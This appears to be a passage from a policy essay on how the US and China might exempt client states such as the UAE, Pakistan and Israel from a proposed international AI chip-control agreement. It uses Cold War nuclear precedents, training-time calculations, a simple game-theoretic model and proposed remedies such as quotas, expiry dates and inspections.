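The Cold War clients that won exemptions could usually harm their patron's interests if it refused. Joint denial would remove one way to do this, because a partner that Washington refused could no longer buy from Beijing. Promises to avoid Huawei, which helped the UAE and Saudi Arabia get their chips, would be worth much less.

The Gulf states would still have bases and money to offer. The UAE's position resembles Pakistan's in the 1980s because Washington needs its help against Iran and may lose interest when the conflict ends. But the UAE has invested in leading American AI companies, which gives them a reason to speak up for it after the war, whereas Pakistan had no comparable allies in American business.

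Israel could rely on its support within the United States, as it did in 1969. It can apparently already buy American AI chips without a license, so an American president might let it join the agreement and then resist intrusive inspections of its military data centers. Arab governments would see the same problem in this arrangement that they have complained about with the NPT.

If China exempted a partner, it would most likely be Pakistan, which it has long supported as a counterweight to India. But Pakistan does not seem to have anything China urgently needs for AI, and China may have few of its best chips to spare. Another reason for restraint is that India would ask Washington for the same treatment if Pakistan got chips outside the rules.

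Russia is too strong for China to treat as a client. It has its own nuclear arsenal, and China could not force it to accept inspectors as Washington forced Taiwan to. Scher and colleagues expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests, and they leave open which states might join the executive council later. Russia would probably ask for a seat, which would be worth more to it than a waiver because it could then veto inspections of its own sites.

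Some American partners have leverage that no nuclear client had, because they make the technology. Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Belfield suggests that allies left out of an American AI project could pool these resources in their own project, although he doubts that the East Asian allies would risk losing American protection. Taiwan is also a difficult case because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan follow the rules without formally joining, as it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT.

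Whether partners would be exempt depends largely on how dangerous each patron thinks a partner's AI would be. If the leaders in Washington and Beijing shared the drafters' fear of human extinction, no base or investment would be worth the risk. If they saw AI mainly as a valuable technology with some risks, they would weigh the partner's services against the danger, much as Reagan did with Pakistan. The chip approvals of 2025 and 2026 suggest Washington is much closer to the second view. The drafters say neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept their agreement.

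### Four forms of exemption

A patron could exempt a partner in at least four ways, which differ in who controls the chips and how much the rival can see.

| Form | Closest example | Who controls the chips | What the rival can see | How the patron ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed status | The UAE under the American rule of July 2026 | The partner | The published terms | Changes the rule |
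| Tacit exemption | Nixon's acceptance of Israel's bomb | The partner | Large sites, but not what the patron has agreed to | Starts enforcing the rules |
| Chips on partner soil, run by the patron's companies | American-owned data centers planned for Qatar | The patron's companies | The site, but perhaps not the customers | Orders its companies to stop |
| Remote access | A partner renting chips in the patron's own country | The patron's companies | Very little without the rental records | Closes the account |

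A listed status is the easiest kind to hold a patron to. The rival knows what the partner is getting and can object or ask for an equivalent. Every other partner can also cite the listing in its own negotiations.

Tacit exemptions would work less well than they did for nuclear weapons. Kissinger could hope to keep Israel's bomb from becoming an established fact because few people could see it. A large data center is harder to hide because it needs a big site and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100s or their equivalent would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with around 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. Any secret would therefore have to be about what the chips were doing. The US and China might both know about a site and still disagree over whether its owner was training a new model or only running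 an old one.

If the patron's companies run the chips in another country, they can refuse prohibited jobs, but the host could still seize the chips in a crisis. The drafters mention this as a possible advantage. They suggest that members could place important data centers in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

Remote access would be the easiest to reconcile with a joint denial. The draft does not stop non-members from renting chips inside member states, where inspectors would still enforce the training limit, although the drafters say members could ban this too. A partner would get the ordinary benefits of AI without owning the hardware, but it would depend on a foreign company that could cut it off overnight. Governments buying "sovereign AI" want to avoid that dependence.

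The patron would have to know who was renting compute. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) thinks cloud companies could soon check their customers' identities as banks do, but warns that a customer refused by one company could split its work among several.

### How quickly a partner could pass the training limit

The time a training run takes is

total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

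If each chip can perform 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and the operator gets 40 percent of that in practice, each chip contributes 10^15 FLOP per second. The 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 would together perform 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per second and pass the draft's limit in about eight hours. The table repeats the calculation for larger runs and for 100,000 chips, roughly the number meant for Qatar's state AI company. The figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, comes from Belfield.

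| Size of training run | 35,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit | 7.9 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit | 165 days | 58 days |

The chip's speed is an assumption. Scher and colleagues rate the H100, an older chip, at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the assumed chip is about two and a half times as fast. Their worked example implies about 2 × 10^15 operations per second for the H100 in less precise 8-bit arithmetic, and the draft would count those operations in full. A partner with 35,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic would need 20 hours to pass the limit and 418 days to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With 100,000, it would need 7 hours and 146 days. The longest run would take much longer on the slower chip, but the partner would still pass the draft's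 limit within a day.

A partner could pass the limit without building anything catastrophic. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. The draft sets the limit low because nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be before training it, and because better methods have been reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a result that took 35,000 chips 165 days would take the same chips 55 days a year later and 18 days the year after that. The draft would restrict research to slow these improvements.

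The same chips would be far too slow for the largest runs that companies might attempt. Belfield thinks a run of about 10^29 FLOP may be possible by 2030, which would take 35,000 of the assumed chips about 90 years. An exemption of this size would not help a partner overtake its patron, but it would matter a great deal if models far behind the leaders could already be dangerous.

There would also be very little warning. The draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors after the council decides to send them, and 35,000 chips could pass the limit three times in that time. By comparison, the IAEA's shortest estimate for turning nuclear material into bomb components is about a week.

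### One exemption for another

If China discovered that the United States was letting the UAE run uninspected chips, it could leave the agreement, but it would then lose whatever protection the agreement still gave. It would lose less by allowing Pakistan the same freedom, which Pakistan would probably already be requesting. The United States could hardly object without drawing attention to the UAE.

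A simple model shows when both patrons would refuse to exempt their partners. A patron that exempts its partner gains b each year in bases, investment or chip sales, but loses g from the danger that the partner's AI poses to the patron itself. If the rival responds by exempting its own partner, the patron loses a further h each year.

If b is greater than g, each patron would like to exempt its partner while the rival holds back. If b − g is also less than h, both are worse off when both do it. What keeps a patron honest is the expected reply, but the rival can reply only after it has noticed. If noticing takes k years, and each patron values a gain next year at a fraction δ of the same gain now, then holding back is worthwhile when

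b − g ≤ δ^k × h

With invented values of 30 for b, 10 for g, 40 for h and 0.9 for δ, the patron's net gain from exempting its partner is 20 a year, and it will hold back if it expects the rival to notice within about six years. If a war raises the value of the partner's help to 45, the net gain becomes 35, and the patron will hold back only if it expects the rival to notice within a year. If the help is worth 55, the net gain of 45 exceeds the harm of 40 from the rival's reply, so the patron will grant the exemption even if the rival notices immediately.

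An agreement is therefore most likely to survive if exemptions are discovered quickly, which inspectors can help with, and if neither patron badly needs its partner, which no treaty can guarantee. The model also assumes that the two patrons are equal, but the United States can offer its partners far more advanced chips than China can. A Chinese exemption for Pakistan might therefore not worry Washington much. China would have more effect on Washington if it demanded better chips for itself or refused to admit inspectors at home.

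Other partners would react too. Saudi Arabia would want whatever the UAE had, as it does now. The NPT survived a few exemptions because most states were still willing to go without the bomb, and Coe and Vaynman argue that it needs this willing compliance. A chip agreement could probably survive a few exemptions as well. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that compliance is easier to check when AI chips are concentrated in a few countries, because fewer governments have to cooperate. Each exempted partner with its own data centers would add another government that has to cooperate.

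### Whether a chip exemption is easier to take back

No American president could take the bomb away from Israel or Pakistan once they had it. A patron seems to have more leverage over a client's chips, which age quickly, while plutonium lasts for decades. Belfield argues that a buyer must keep purchasing new generations of chips to stay competitive. Chips also need power, spare parts and software, some of which the original sellers supply. A patron could delay the next delivery, which would be less drastic than withdrawing troops.

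Governments can also count chips more easily than they could count centrifuge parts. Belfield reports that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each dual-use item that the main nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He thinks a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies.

Washington had similar advantages during the Cold War. The Phantoms it sold to Israel and the F-16s it sold to Pakistan also aged and needed spare parts, yet neither Nixon nor Reagan withheld the planes. A patron might be just as reluctant to withhold chips.

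It might be even more reluctant, because so many people profit from the sales. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 and put a 25 percent tariff on it, so the government itself gains from the trade. The same article describes reports of widespread smuggling through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. French companies also hoped to profit from selling reprocessing plants, but they had only a few possible buyers.

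The chips' civilian uses add to this reluctance. A patron that cut off a partner would also cut off its hospitals, banks and software companies, and any American or Chinese companies that had built data centers there. That makes the threat more painful but also harder to carry out. Cutting off reactor fuel posed a milder version of this problem, because the country could usually generate electricity another way.

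People can also use chips remotely, so an exemption for the UAE could benefit a Chinese company that rents computing power there, unless the patron also controls rentals. The owner of a nuclear plant has no similarly quick way to let customers abroad use it. Even Khan's network had to ship centrifuges and train people to run them.

AI also has no equivalent of the limit on nuclear testing, which worked partly because a test is hard to hide. A training run may be no easier to detect from outside than the same data center serving ordinary users.

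The trained model is even harder to control, because a patron can disable chips but can't delete a model that the partner has already copied. Khrushchev likewise couldn't take back what his advisers had taught the Chinese.

As its chips age, a partner falls behind the leaders, but it can still reach a fixed level of AI capability, and improved methods would let it get more out of its old chips each year. A patron could probably end a partner's future access to computing power more easily than it could end a nuclear program, but it could do little about the models the partner had already trained.

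### Possible remedies

**Equal quotas** would address the problem of reciprocal exemptions. If each patron could supply its partners with the same amount of computing power, neither could claim that the other had gone further. The quota would have to be set in terms of processing capacity, because American and Chinese chips differ so much. It would not protect the draft's training limit, however, because on the assumptions used above, a partner could pass 10^24 FLOP within a year with only 32 chips. A cap of about 16,000 chips would keep a partner from reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP within a year, unless several partners pooled their chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that separate data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each might be able to do a large training run together.

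**Expiry dates** would stop a wartime favor from becoming permanent. G42's license-free status, for example, lasts 270 days unless Washington extends it. But 270 days is long enough for 35,000 of the assumed chips to complete a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run with more than three months to spare. A patron that can renew an exemption by itself will tend to do so, as Reagan did when he signed one certificate after another for Pakistan. It would be better if an exemption lapsed unless both patrons agreed to extend it. The council's consensus rule, which protects exemptions when inspections are at issue, would then make them harder to extend.

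**A ban on exemptions above a threshold** would let partners have chips but hold them to the same training limit as everyone else. This is the most sensible limit on exemptions, since most civilian users want to run existing models and do not need to train large ones. But a patron may not punish a partner that exceeds the limit, just as the United States did not punish Pakistan for exceeding Reagan's limit on uranium enrichment.

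Hardware might make the penalty automatic. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it. But Ansari reports that chips able to meter their own use do not yet exist even as working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread.

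A cruder method could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center's chips into groups, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could run models for users but could not combine efficiently for a large training run. Belfield would consider letting states that could not buy normal chips buy ones with restricted connections.

In Scher and Thiergart's example, each group has 128 chips. At the assumed speed, one group would need about 124 years to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but only 90 days to pass the draft's limit. Slow connections would therefore rule out the largest runs, but enforcing the draft's limit would also require smaller groups or inspectors on site.

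**Common inspection** would do the most to make the other remedies work, since quotas and thresholds mean little if nobody can check them. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras without waiting for new hardware. Telling what the chips are doing is harder. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only with cooperating operators. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to hide a run. He argues that it is enough for inspectors to detect tampering with their equipment, as the IAEA does, even if they cannot prevent it.

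Inspections would reassure both patrons only if American and Chinese inspectors could enter exempted sites as well as ordinary ones. Washington would have to ask the UAE to admit Chinese officials to data centers used by its armed forces and by American companies. Israel, which restricted even the American visits to Dimona, would be harder to persuade.
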